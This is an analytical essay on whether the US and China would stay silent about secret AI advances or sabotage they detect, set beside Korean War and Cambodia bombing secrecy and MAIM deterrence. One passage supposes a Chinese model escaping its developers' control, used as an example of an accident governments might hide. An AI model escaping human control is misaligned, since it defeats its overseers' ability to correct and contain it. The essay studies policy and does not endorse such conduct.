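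Much of the argument about detection comes from a 2025 proposal for deterrence by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argued that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, and that the threat of sabotage could discourage such attempts. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The deterrence works only if each state can tell roughly how far the other has got.

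In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gave four reasons to doubt that AI rivals can see each other's unpublicised progress. Computing power, chips and data centres are imperfect guides to progress, because better algorithms, architectures or ways of learning from data can matter as much. Progress may come in bursts that are over before spies can report them. There are many laboratories to watch at once, some with several sites. And the spying needed to watch a rival can also be used to steal its research, so it may raise tensions.

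Arnold's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones, partly because of improved algorithms. R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, as well as many leading AI developers. A government that had only counted DeepSeek's chips would have underestimated the company.

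Developers may not know how capable their own unreleased models are. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that they can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and that further training and better supporting software can improve a model considerably after its main training run. A foreign government has to make the same judgement from a distance. MIRI therefore recommends watching chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than capabilities.

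AI progress also produces nothing like the fallout that revealed the Soviet bomb in 1949, and even then some senior American officials resisted the conclusion until they saw more evidence. According to a Modern War Institute article, either power is unlikely to have intelligence showing exactly when a rival had crossed the threshold to superintelligence. People may recognise a major advance in AI only gradually, especially if they disagree about what would count as one.

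Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They argued that frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that most laboratories have security lax enough for a capable state to obtain their information. They also expected fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. States could then add verification, such as data centre inspections.

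Abandoning the deterrence proposal would not make AI easier to observe, but this doesn't answer Arnold's doubt about whether deterrence would work. A rival's large data centres show that it has the means to make progress, but not what it has achieved. Lax security is a better answer, because spies inside a laboratory can learn about algorithms and unreleased models, but it works only while security stays poor. Inspections would help too, though MIRI objects that the proposal is circular if states must threaten sabotage to get inspections and need inspections to know when to threaten it.

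Construction alone is weak evidence of a secret AI project, while an internal document can be much stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose state B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that state A is secretly training a major new model, and then sees A build a huge data centre. If the chance of A building one was 90 percent with such a project and 50 percent without it, B should raise its estimate only to 31 percent. If B also obtains an internal document that is eight times as likely to exist if the project is real, its estimate should rise to 78 percent.

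If a state mistakes a rival's national cloud service for a secret AI project, or misses a real breakthrough, its silence is not collusion. Governments may also not know about progress in their own countries, since private companies do much of the leading work. If one company learns something about another, their governments may still not know it.

Rivals probably have the best opportunities to collude over what their spies learn. They can easily see each other's large data centres, but so can journalists and anyone who buys satellite images. Almost nobody outside a company, usually including its rivals, can see its unreleased models. A secret that a rival knows and the public doesn't will therefore tend to come from an informant, a hacked network or an intercepted message. Arnold thought in 2025 that Chinese intelligence services had the easier task because Western laboratories were poorly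 secured, although American analysts got some help from China's habit of publishing its models. If that is still true, Beijing may have more American secrets to keep than Washington has Chinese ones.

When a rival relies on spying to track unpublicised progress, its silence is harder to interpret, because it may be protecting a source rather than trying to control escalation. Washington had evidence of the Soviet pilots in the Korean War besides its secret intercepts, but evidence of an unreleased AI model may come only from spies.

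### Ambiguity as a danger

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which Kreps defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan autonomously across many domains. States then don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend, or what would provoke them. They may assume the worst and arm, which alarms their rivals. Kreps compares this with the crises of the early nuclear age, and thinks AI may be worse in one respect, because missiles can be counted while AI progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computer clusters.

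Kreps concludes that a quick and reasonably transparent path to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because competition encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's case depends heavily on transparency. A fast race in secret would shorten the ambiguous period but also leave rivals less time to correct their mistakes.

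The argument is a strong objection to hiding progress from a rival government, which may imagine something worse than the truth, but a weaker one to rivals keeping from the public what they know about each other. Kreps assumes only enough openness for key governments and competing companies to follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. Two governments that knew these things about each other could avoid many of the misjudgements Kreps fears, even if their publics knew nothing.

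It may be hard to hide progress from the public without also hiding it from the rival. The signs that Kreps lists include published evaluations, disclosures about models and estimates of the computing power used to train them. If companies stopped publishing these to avoid alarming the public, rival governments would lose them too and have to depend more on spies. They would then probably know less about each other, and what they did know would be harder to check.

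Even if B has discovered A's model, B's silence doesn't reduce A's uncertainty. A can't tell how much further it can go before B reacts, and may take the silence as permission, as Eisenhower seems to have done with the U-2 flights.

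## Would AI rivals stay silent about what they detect?

If Chinese spies learned that an American company had a far better model than any it had released, Beijing could tell the world or keep quiet. Washington would have the same choice about a Chinese model. Carson's argument predicts silence if publicity would provoke escalation that both governments fear, if few others know the secret, and if the government that found out can safely leave its rival alone. All three premises are harder to defend for AI than for the Korean War.

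### What escalation would mean

Over Korea, escalation meant a bigger war. AI rivals could escalate in at least four ways.

| Form of escalation | What it would involve | How publicity might encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster development | More money and chips, and less time for safety checks | Politicians and investors would want their side to catch up |
| Tighter export controls | New American limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Evidence of Chinese progress would help those who want the limits |
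| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a rival's training run or damaging its equipment | Probably very little, because intelligence agencies can act without public support |
| Preventive attack | Openly destroying data centres or chip factories before the rival grows stronger | Leaders might have to act on a threat they had called intolerable |

Two rival governments will collude to keep a secret only if both would lose from the reaction to publicity. Of the possible reactions, only a preventive attack would come close to large-scale escalation in Carson's sense. Faster development is much more likely, and some governments would welcome it. Tighter export controls would hurt China more than the United States, so an American official who wants them has a reason to publicise Chinese progress.

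The earlier inequality allowed for only one kind of escalation. With several, the expected harm from publicity is the sum of each kind's added probability multiplied by its harm. Suppose publicity makes a faster race 30 percentage points more likely, with a harm of 10, sabotage 5 points more likely, with a harm of 20, and a preventive attack 2 points more likely, with a harm of 200. With these invented numbers, the total is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, the same as in the original example. For a government that rules out a preventive attack, the expected harm falls to 4. If it also doesn't mind a faster race, the expected harm falls to 1, which is less than the 2 it gains by exposing its rival.

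The most dangerous kind of escalation, an attack on a rival's project, also depends least on publicity. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if a state believes superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, it should see a rival's project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project is finished. The rival could avoid that risk by keeping its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think the scale required probably makes secrecy impossible.

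Silence doesn't help much with this danger, because the frightened government already knows about the project. In Korea, by contrast, the people who might have demanded a wider war didn't know about the Soviet pilots. If state B's cabinet is the most likely to order an attack on state A's data centres, keeping the news from B's parliament removes only part of the risk. Suppose a war would do 100 units of harm, and publicity would raise its probability from 10 to 13 percent. Publicity then adds an expected harm of 3, only 1 more than B's gain of 2 from speaking.

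### Hawks in Washington, doves in the polls

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 partly tested how Americans react to news of a rival's progress. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had told senior American officials it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Five months later DeepSeek caught up. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, called it a jarring moment for the company, its competitors and the government.

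Hawks used R1's release to support their case. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so the model can hardly have been the reason. The best-known call for a crash programme came before R1, in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence its top recommendation.

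DeepSeek therefore seems to have given hawks a new argument for what they already wanted. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, made a similar point in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), describing the race with China as mostly a rationalisation of American policy after the fact. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

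These hawks work mainly in government and the technology industry, and the wider public is much less eager. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for AP-NORC, also highlights this result. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important, whereas in 1951 a majority had wanted to bomb Manchuria.

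The poll doesn't show how Americans would react to news that China had secretly pulled ahead. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still want to match a rival. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and a hidden Chinese lead would be strong evidence for that view, so an American president who wanted to speed up would have good reason to reveal it. Carson's motive for silence would apply to a president who was trying to slow down and feared that the news would make this impossible.

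Where the pressure is mostly dovish, a government in a hurry might hide its own most alarming results so that voters don't demand a halt. It might even hide a rival's accident. If American spies learned that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control, publishing the news would embarrass Beijing, but it would also strengthen Americans who want to slow AI development at home. Both governments might then keep quiet about the same accident. Shulsky's account, in which a government hides enemy action that would frighten its own public, would explain their silence better than an effort to prevent escalation, though outsiders could easily confuse the two.

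Chinese leaders have less to fear from voters, so any hawks who worry them are likely to be officials, military officers and company executives. Many of these hawks could learn of an American breakthrough through official channels. Publicity would add little to the pressure they can already apply, and Beijing is already pursuing one obvious response, making more chips at home.

### Do leaders want restraint?

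Senior American officials talk openly about winning the AI race. Trump has said the United States leads China "by a lot", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says it must keep that lead. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, says it cannot lose "the AI arms race". If escalation means building AI faster, these officials want it, so they have no reason to prevent it by keeping a Chinese advance quiet.

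Chinese policy looks more restrained, at least on paper. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build such a system would probably require. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks Beijing cares more about using AI throughout the economy. But Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into China's approach than into America's.

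A government might also show restraint because it lacks the means to move faster. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for keeping China behind, attributes China's lag mainly to a shortage of advanced chips. A government that holds back only because it lacks chips would speed up if it got them. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. However, Transformer also quotes a specialist who links China's strategy to its shortage of chips and capital.

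The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing may be content to let the Americans reach artificial general intelligence first, then copy the technology and try to put it to better use. A government with that plan would have a strong reason to keep quiet about an unreleased American model that its spies had seen, because exposing it would prompt the company to tighten security. Its silence would be meant to protect an intelligence source, so it would not be collusion.

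Both governments probably dread attacks on their data centres, and even leaders who welcome a faster race may want to keep it from turning into a war. This premise therefore holds for the most dangerous kinds of escalation but not the most common ones. It gives leaders a reason to hide facts that might lead to an attack, such as evidence that a rival is close to a decisive advantage, but hardly any reason to hide ordinary progress.

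### A cartel with published rules

AI powers may still share other interests. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel," in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinctive hardware, or require the systems to explain their decisions in ways that people can check.

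Vaynman and Volpe argue that ordinary arms control barely works for AI because the same model can plan deliveries or a bombing campaign. Inspectors would have to look deep inside a model to learn how it is being used, which would expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. If military AI carried visible marks, rivals could see more of what they cared about without having to reveal as much about everything else.

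Vaynman and Volpe also use the word "collusion", but the cartel they describe is almost the opposite of Carson's tacit collusion. Its members would negotiate rules, enforce them, and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. The cartel would work by making military systems easier to recognise, whereas silent rivals depend on outsiders not finding out. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets, which they could hardly do if the arrangement were secret.

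A cartel could reduce the need for silence by giving each side less reason to suspect hidden weapons. But a state that wanted to hide a military system could leave off the watermark, so the standards would work only if members could detect cheating. Members that detected it would still have to choose between exposing it and staying silent.

### Companies that tell the world themselves

Beijing can't help keep an American AI capability secret once an American company has announced it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the next month it cited the model in arguing for tighter export controls and for locking in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It reported that Firefox's makers, who had access to the model, had fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It also quoted a Chinese analyst's complaint that China was still sharpening swords while the other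 side had mounted a Gatling gun.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to make such announcements, since they need to attract customers, investors and staff. Vaynman and Volpe assume these incentives will keep most breakthroughs public. Chinese companies have gone further and published many of the models themselves. But Anthropic notes that some of these companies now seem to be keeping their best models private. American spies would then have more to discover that the US government could choose to keep quiet about.

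Companies also discover what their rivals are doing, and they can disclose it without a government's permission. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation attacks, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries. After these disclosures, the US government could not have kept the attacks secret by staying silent.

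People may also claim that a rival has made a secret breakthrough without knowing whether it has. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Even if a government kept quiet about a real Chinese project, companies might describe something like it in public.

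### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. They also said DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had taken.

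The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. China's foreign ministry rejected the charges as unfounded smears and called for more cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were planning to meet later that month, and observers expected them to discuss AI. If the US government had feared a severe Chinese reaction, it probably would not have made the charges then.

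The affair counts against the idea that Washington will always keep quiet about hidden Chinese conduct it detects. The companies had disguised their activity, the agencies worked out who was responsible, and exposing them offered clear gains, including more support for restricting Chinese access to American models. But the activity was already largely public. American companies had made the accusation in February, and the White House had repeated it publicly in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported at the time. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, later described increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones.

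The accusation is also weak evidence of what Washington would do if it discovered a Chinese lead. Accusing a company of copying implies that it is behind. On the day of the advisory, Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The administration can expose distillation without looking weak, but it would have to take back that boast if it revealed that a Chinese laboratory was ahead. Shulsky's explanation, that governments keep quiet to hide weakness, therefore applies better to a rival's lead than to a rival's theft.

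According to the agencies, the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, well over a year before the White House's accusation in April. Officials may have kept quiet for part of that time, but they may also have been gathering evidence or leaving the matter to the companies. We would need a record of officials who wanted to speak and feared the consequences before we could call the delay collusion. An official assessment that a rival had made a secret AI advance, with a note explaining why nobody should mention it, would be much stronger evidence for the theory than any analogy with Korea. Governments would classify such a document, and historians waited about four decades for the equivalent Soviet records of the air war.

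### Can a government afford to leave a rival's lead alone?

In the original example, publicity added 8 of expected harm and state B gained 2 by exposing state A, for a net harm of 6. If the harm from leaving A alone, s, is 7, B should expose A even if nobody else could ever reveal the secret.

But s should include only the harm that B could prevent by speaking. Suppose the total harm to B from A's lead would be 35, and speaking would prevent a fifth of it by helping B catch up or by putting pressure on A. Then s is 7. If B could catch up almost as quickly without telling anyone why, s would be much smaller.

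The United States may be in that position, because private companies do most of the building. Chan cites estimates that American spending on data centres and computing will reach at least a trillion dollars in 2027. An American president who learned of a Chinese breakthrough could privately warn a few company executives and let them redirect some of that money. Publicity might still help companies get electricity and planning permission, since many communities now oppose new data centres.

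The total harm also matters, and Fearon gives reasons to think people exaggerate it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that advanced AI is very unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, because to do so it would have to let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop every weapon the enemy launched.

A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no realistic way to test the whole operation. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would be even harder to build, and an enemy could bypass it by smuggling bombs into the country. Fearon answers many of the cleverer threats by pointing to a cheap response that doesn't require advanced AI.

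North Korea is Fearon's best example. It has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater risk. Better AI makes a state stronger without making it care more about what is at stake. If Fearon is right, either China or the United States could fall well behind the other in AI and still be safe from conquest.

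Fearon's argument lowers s a good deal but leaves it above zero, because he doesn't claim that a lead would be worthless. Better targeting and hacking could help a state seize territory that its enemy would not risk nuclear war to defend, and could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. A lead would also bring wealth. Suppose the argument cuts the total harm in the example from 35 to 10. Then s falls from 7 to 2, and B does better by staying silent as long as the chance of a leak is below about 31 percent.

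Others expect a lead to matter far more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might reveal the position of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an effective missile shield possible, and so give one state a monopoly of power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and new missile submarines might be out of date before they first went to sea. In reply to this sort of worry, Fearon's chapter includes Andrew Lim's suggestion that governments could put the submarines in large inland lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

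Fearon's argument seems stronger for the next few years, because a state needs time to turn research into working weapons and its enemies can use that time to respond. The argument is less certain over decades. But B's decision depends on what its leaders believe, and they may not know whom to trust. Pruet and colleagues, who wrote their paper for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security figures, and none felt able to predict how AI would change security. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, told them that decision-makers heard both that AI would end the human race and that it couldn't add four-digit numbers.

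A belief that leads are decisive can give a government reasons both to reveal what it detects and to stay silent. If B thinks A's lead will do it 100 of harm, so that s is 20, silence is worthwhile only if publicity would do more than 22 of expected harm. That could happen if the same belief made the public panic. If publicity raised the chance of a war that does 100 of harm from 2 to 30 percent, it would add 28 of expected harm, and B should keep quiet if the chance of a leak was below about 18 percent. So a government could believe that it was losing the most important race in history and still decide not to tell anyone. It would have to be very sure that the secret would hold, and it would probably look for a way to stop A in secret.

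Out of the same concern with beliefs, Mueller argues that a country that leads in AI should avoid overselling its military power when its rival feels insecure, because a frightened rival may attack even if the technology can't do what people claim. This advice is about how a country describes its own progress, and it is meant to calm the rival government, whereas the states Carson describes are trying to avoid alarming everyone else.

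Mueller doubts that Washington can follow the advice very well. Companies and individuals have much more influence than the government over what people expect from AI, and many of them make money by raising those expectations. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the AI war. Wang, who then ran a company that sold AI services to the Pentagon, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns of the dangers of such a contest.

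### Sabotage is a closer match

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Covert sabotage resembles the hidden acts in Carson's theory much more than technical progress does.

Suppose A's hackers slip small errors into the software that B's leading company uses to train a model. The model turns out badly, and engineers spend three months looking for the cause. B's intelligence service then traces the errors to A. If B publishes the evidence, its hawks can call for retaliation against an attack, which they couldn't do if A had merely built a better model. If B says nothing, it can repair the software, improve its security, and perhaps do the same to A. Both governments would be worse off if secret tampering escalated to open attacks on each other's data centres.

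B also loses less by staying silent here. By the time B knows what happened, most of the damage is in the past, whereas a rival's lead may keep growing. Denials are easy to believe because training runs sometimes fail on their own. Suppose s is 2, and publicity would raise the chance of a large war from 2 to 15 percent because people want revenge. If the other numbers keep their original values, B does better to stay silent as long as the chance of a leak is below 50 percent. Sukin and Hedgecock's cadets chose milder responses after deniable attacks, which gives some reason to doubt the 15 percent figure.

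Sabotage can also deter a rival without any publicity. For the threat to work, each government's leaders must believe the other will wreck a dangerous project. Each government therefore has to recognise the other's sabotage, but their publics don't need to. This is very close to Carson's backstage, where the rival sees what the audience can't. Israel hoped Assad would understand the raid on Syria's reactor in the same way.

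Some of the safeguards that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would be hard to reconcile with this tacit restraint. For example, they want states to communicate clear escalation ladders, so that each side knows which projects will provoke which responses. If B announced its ladder in public, its own hawks could demand that it carry out every response it had listed. B could explain the ladder to A in private, but if the two governments then agreed on it, their restraint would no longer be tacit. Mueller adds that an exact red line lets an opponent go right up to it.

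The victim is also likely to be a company. Its engineers will know that something went wrong, its investors may be entitled to an explanation, and it may prefer to blame a foreign government rather than its own mistakes. A government could ask the company to keep quiet, as Israel asked friendly governments to do, but a large laboratory has many employees who could talk. An attack that destroyed a data centre would be even harder to hide, so silence is realistic mainly for subtler sabotage.

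Mueller points out that the attacks a state can most easily conceal or deny may do only limited damage. To hold back a determined rival, A would therefore have to keep attacking, and B's silence might encourage A by suggesting that B would tolerate the damage. Each new attack would raise the harm B suffers by staying silent. With the numbers above, once that harm reached 11, B should expose A even if it was certain that nobody else would.

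## What mutual silence costs

A saboteur or a government fighting a hidden war has some reason to try again if no one complains publicly, as Carson conceded to E-International Relations. Collusion makes intervention less risky, so a state confident that its rival won't expose it may be more willing to intervene in the first place. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences.

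### When silence invites more interventions

In the original example, publicity raised the chance of a large war from 2 to 10 percent. Silence therefore makes each intervention five times safer, but it makes war more likely overall if it leads to more than about five times as many interventions. If a large war costs 100:

- With exposure, 1 intervention × 10% × 100 = 10 of expected harm.
- With silence, 6 interventions × 2% × 100 = 12 of expected harm.

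A sixfold increase is a lot, but these sums include only the danger of a large war. Each intervention also harms people in the country where it takes place. If that harm is 3 each time, the total is 13 for one exposed intervention and 15 for just three hidden ones. The two rivals may ignore this harm because foreigners bear it, so an arrangement that suits both of them can do more damage than it prevents.

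Silence leaves other deterrents in place. Carson pointed out that a rival can retaliate covertly, and American pilots in Korea shot down Soviet MiGs that their own government wouldn't mention. The moral hazard is worst when the rival neither complains nor hits back. Its size is hard to judge because nobody can count the interventions that governments decided against for fear of exposure.

### The secret bombing of Cambodia

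The secret American bombing of Cambodia grew after the other side kept quiet. Cambodia was officially neutral in the Vietnam War, but its ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, let North Vietnamese forces use bases near the border. On 18 March 1969 the United States sent 48 B-52 bombers against one of these bases. The official plan listed targets in South Vietnam, but ground controllers redirected the aircraft in flight. By May 1970 B-52s had flown 3,875 missions against Cambodia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017).

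President Nixon at first approved a single raid. In an extract from his memoir *White House Years* in Time, Henry Kissinger maintains that the administration meant to acknowledge the bombing if North Vietnam or Cambodia reacted. Neither did, and two months later Nixon ordered attacks on several other bases. Kissinger had seen from the start that the enemy's silence would help. On the night of the first raid, according to State Department records, he told General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that if the North Vietnamese retaliated "without any diplomatic screaming, we are in the driver's seat".

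This looks like moral hazard, though Nixon had been interested in destroying the bases since before he took office and might have expanded the bombing anyway. It is also doubtful that North Vietnam's silence was collusion, because it denied having troops in Cambodia and so could hardly complain that they were being bombed.

Kissinger defended the secrecy as a way to avoid escalation. Announcing the raids might have forced Sihanouk to demand that they stop and encouraged North Vietnam to retaliate, since it could not easily ignore an attack that Washington had admitted. Both claims are plausible. In 1968 Sihanouk told an American envoy that he would shut his eyes to attacks on Vietnamese communists in places where no Cambodians lived, although he later denied authorising the bombing, according to *This Day In History*.

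But the records from 1969 contain more evidence of concern about critics at home. William Rogers, the secretary of state, objected to the first raid because he expected trouble in Congress. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to bomb the bases publicly, so he probably did not think publicity would widen the war. Two days before the raid, Kissinger told Laird that Nixon had approved "something he cannot ever avow", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to acknowledge the raid.

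The strongest evidence against Kissinger's explanation is how long the secrecy lasted. In spring 1970 Nixon openly sent ground troops into Cambodia and said on television that the United States had not moved against the bases for five years. By then he was widening the war himself, Sihanouk had lost power, and the new Cambodian government welcomed the invasion, so neither of Kissinger's reasons still applied. Yet the administration hid the earlier raids for three more years. When a Senate committee asked the Pentagon for records of air operations in Cambodia in March 1973, the Pentagon's report left those raids out.

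Fear of escalation may therefore have contributed to the secrecy at first, but it can't explain the later cover-up. Kissinger is also a poor witness. In July 1973 he told the reporter Seymour Hersh that he had known nothing about the military's false records of the raids. Three hours later he told a colleague, Alexander Haig, that he had known, according to transcripts described by the National Security Archive (2026).

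Carson's theory gives a respectable excuse to leaders who are hiding a war from doves at home. They can claim to be preventing a bigger war, and the secrecy stops outsiders from checking the claim.

### May leaders deceive the public to prevent a war?

Winter-Levy asks how we should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public out of a reasonable desire to avoid a wider war. The argument in their favour is that a lie may do less harm than honesty if the truth would make a large war more likely and leaders can't calm the public by explaining the danger. Such a war could kill many of the people the government is deceiving, and many of them might approve of the lie if they understood the reason for it.

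The best example is probably the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Berreby's *Why Leaders Lie* recounts that President John F. Kennedy's advisers were preparing to invade Cuba and endure a nuclear war. Kennedy instead reached an understanding with Khrushchev that the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States would remove its own from Turkey. Kennedy felt he could not be seen to give in, so he denied the trade. The deal was explicit, but it has the same justification as tacit collusion. The political scientist John Mearsheimer considers the denial a successful strategic lie, according to The American Conservative's *Leviathan's Lies*.

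The New Rambler's *The Bodyguard of Lies* quotes Mearsheimer as looking at international lying from a "strictly utilitarian perspective". Even from that perspective, the lie about Cuba had a drawback, because people who heard only about the Soviet withdrawal could conclude that firmness alone had worked and might demand it again in the next crisis. A government that hides its compromises may therefore strengthen the hawks it is trying to avoid.

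The argument also assumes that leaders will judge honestly whether the truth would be dangerous, but they may have selfish reasons to hide it. Mearsheimer holds that leaders who deceive their own citizens do so because they believe it serves the public interest. The United States Studies Centre's *What Lies Beneath* objects that it is naive to assume this is always true, and the case of Cambodia supports this objection.

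A more basic objection is that citizens can't authorise what they don't know about. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that secret policies therefore undermine a government's right to rule. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, replies that voters in a democracy authorise a procedure for making decisions and are bound by its results even if they haven't examined them. Most people obey laws they have never read. If a policy's authority doesn't depend on its content, Mokrosinska argues, hiding the content doesn't remove that authority, provided the government stays within the limits citizens have set.

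This is a good reply to Kutz, but it justifies less secrecy than it seems to. It could justify Truman's silence about the Soviet pilots if the law allowed him to classify what he knew. It doesn't justify the secrecy about the Cambodian bombing as easily, because giving a legislature false records interferes with the procedure that is supposed to give the government's decisions authority.

Mokrosinska accepts that the loss of accountability is a separate and powerful objection. Even if voters have authorised a secret policy, they can't punish leaders for a bad one they never hear about. The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a partial solution called "second-order publicity". Officials admit that they keep secrets in some area and explain in general terms why they do so and how they decide what to hide. Citizens can then debate the rules without learning the secrets.

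Immanuel Kant proposed a related test, under which actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". The test applies to the maxim, which is the principle behind an act, so it can allow the act itself to be secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a surprise police raid on the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but that hardly makes it unjust, and the police can still defend surprise raids openly.

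A government could announce that it may conceal a rival's provocation when disclosure would risk a major war. The announcement wouldn't reveal any particular incident, but rivals would learn to expect silence, which increases the moral hazard, and hawks would learn that an absence of news doesn't mean nothing has happened. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Keeping the government's rule secret would avoid both problems, but then the public couldn't object to it or check that leaders were following it.

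Hiding provocations from hawks seems easier to defend than hiding wars from doves, because it helps leaders resist a war rather than wage one. But a government can't hide a provocation from hawks without hiding it from the rest of the public. In 1951, secrecy about the Soviet pilots in the Korean War also kept Americans who might have wanted the United States to leave Korea from learning a fact relevant to whether the war was worth its dangers.

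### When the secret comes out late

Late disclosure could anger people more than early disclosure, because they learn about all the deaths at once and may also resent their own government for hiding them, as Weeks warned. Americans learned about their country's operations in Cambodia at three different times, which allows a rough comparison.

| Date | What Americans learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
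| May 1969 | The New York Times reported the B-52 raids, citing officials | The FBI tapped the phones of 17 people to find the leak, and the raids went on |
| Spring 1970 | Nixon announced the ground invasion | Mass protests, and a ban in December on using US ground troops in Laos or Cambodia |
| July 1973 | The Pentagon admitted the secret raids of 1969 and 1970 | Senate hearings that seriously damaged the administration's credibility |

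The open invasion caused the greatest protest, so this comparison doesn't show that late news provokes more anger. But a ground invasion is a bigger step than bombing, and American troops had left Vietnam by 1973. The 1973 disclosure also came during the Watergate scandal, when people already distrusted Nixon. It didn't end the bombing of Cambodia, which Nixon had already agreed two weeks earlier to stop by 15 August unless Congress approved more. A year later, the House Judiciary Committee left the falsified records out of its proposed articles of impeachment.

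The way the secret came out made matters worse for the officials involved. Hal Knight, an air force major who had supervised a radar crew, had burned the records of the real targets after each mission and filed false ones. He wrote to a senator in December 1972 and later testified. Laird then spent three weeks denying that he had ordered any falsification, and each denial gave the Senate committee something new to disprove. He stopped when the committee released a 1969 memorandum with his initials on it. Time's *More Revelations on Bombing* reported that the memorandum showed he had approved false reporting.

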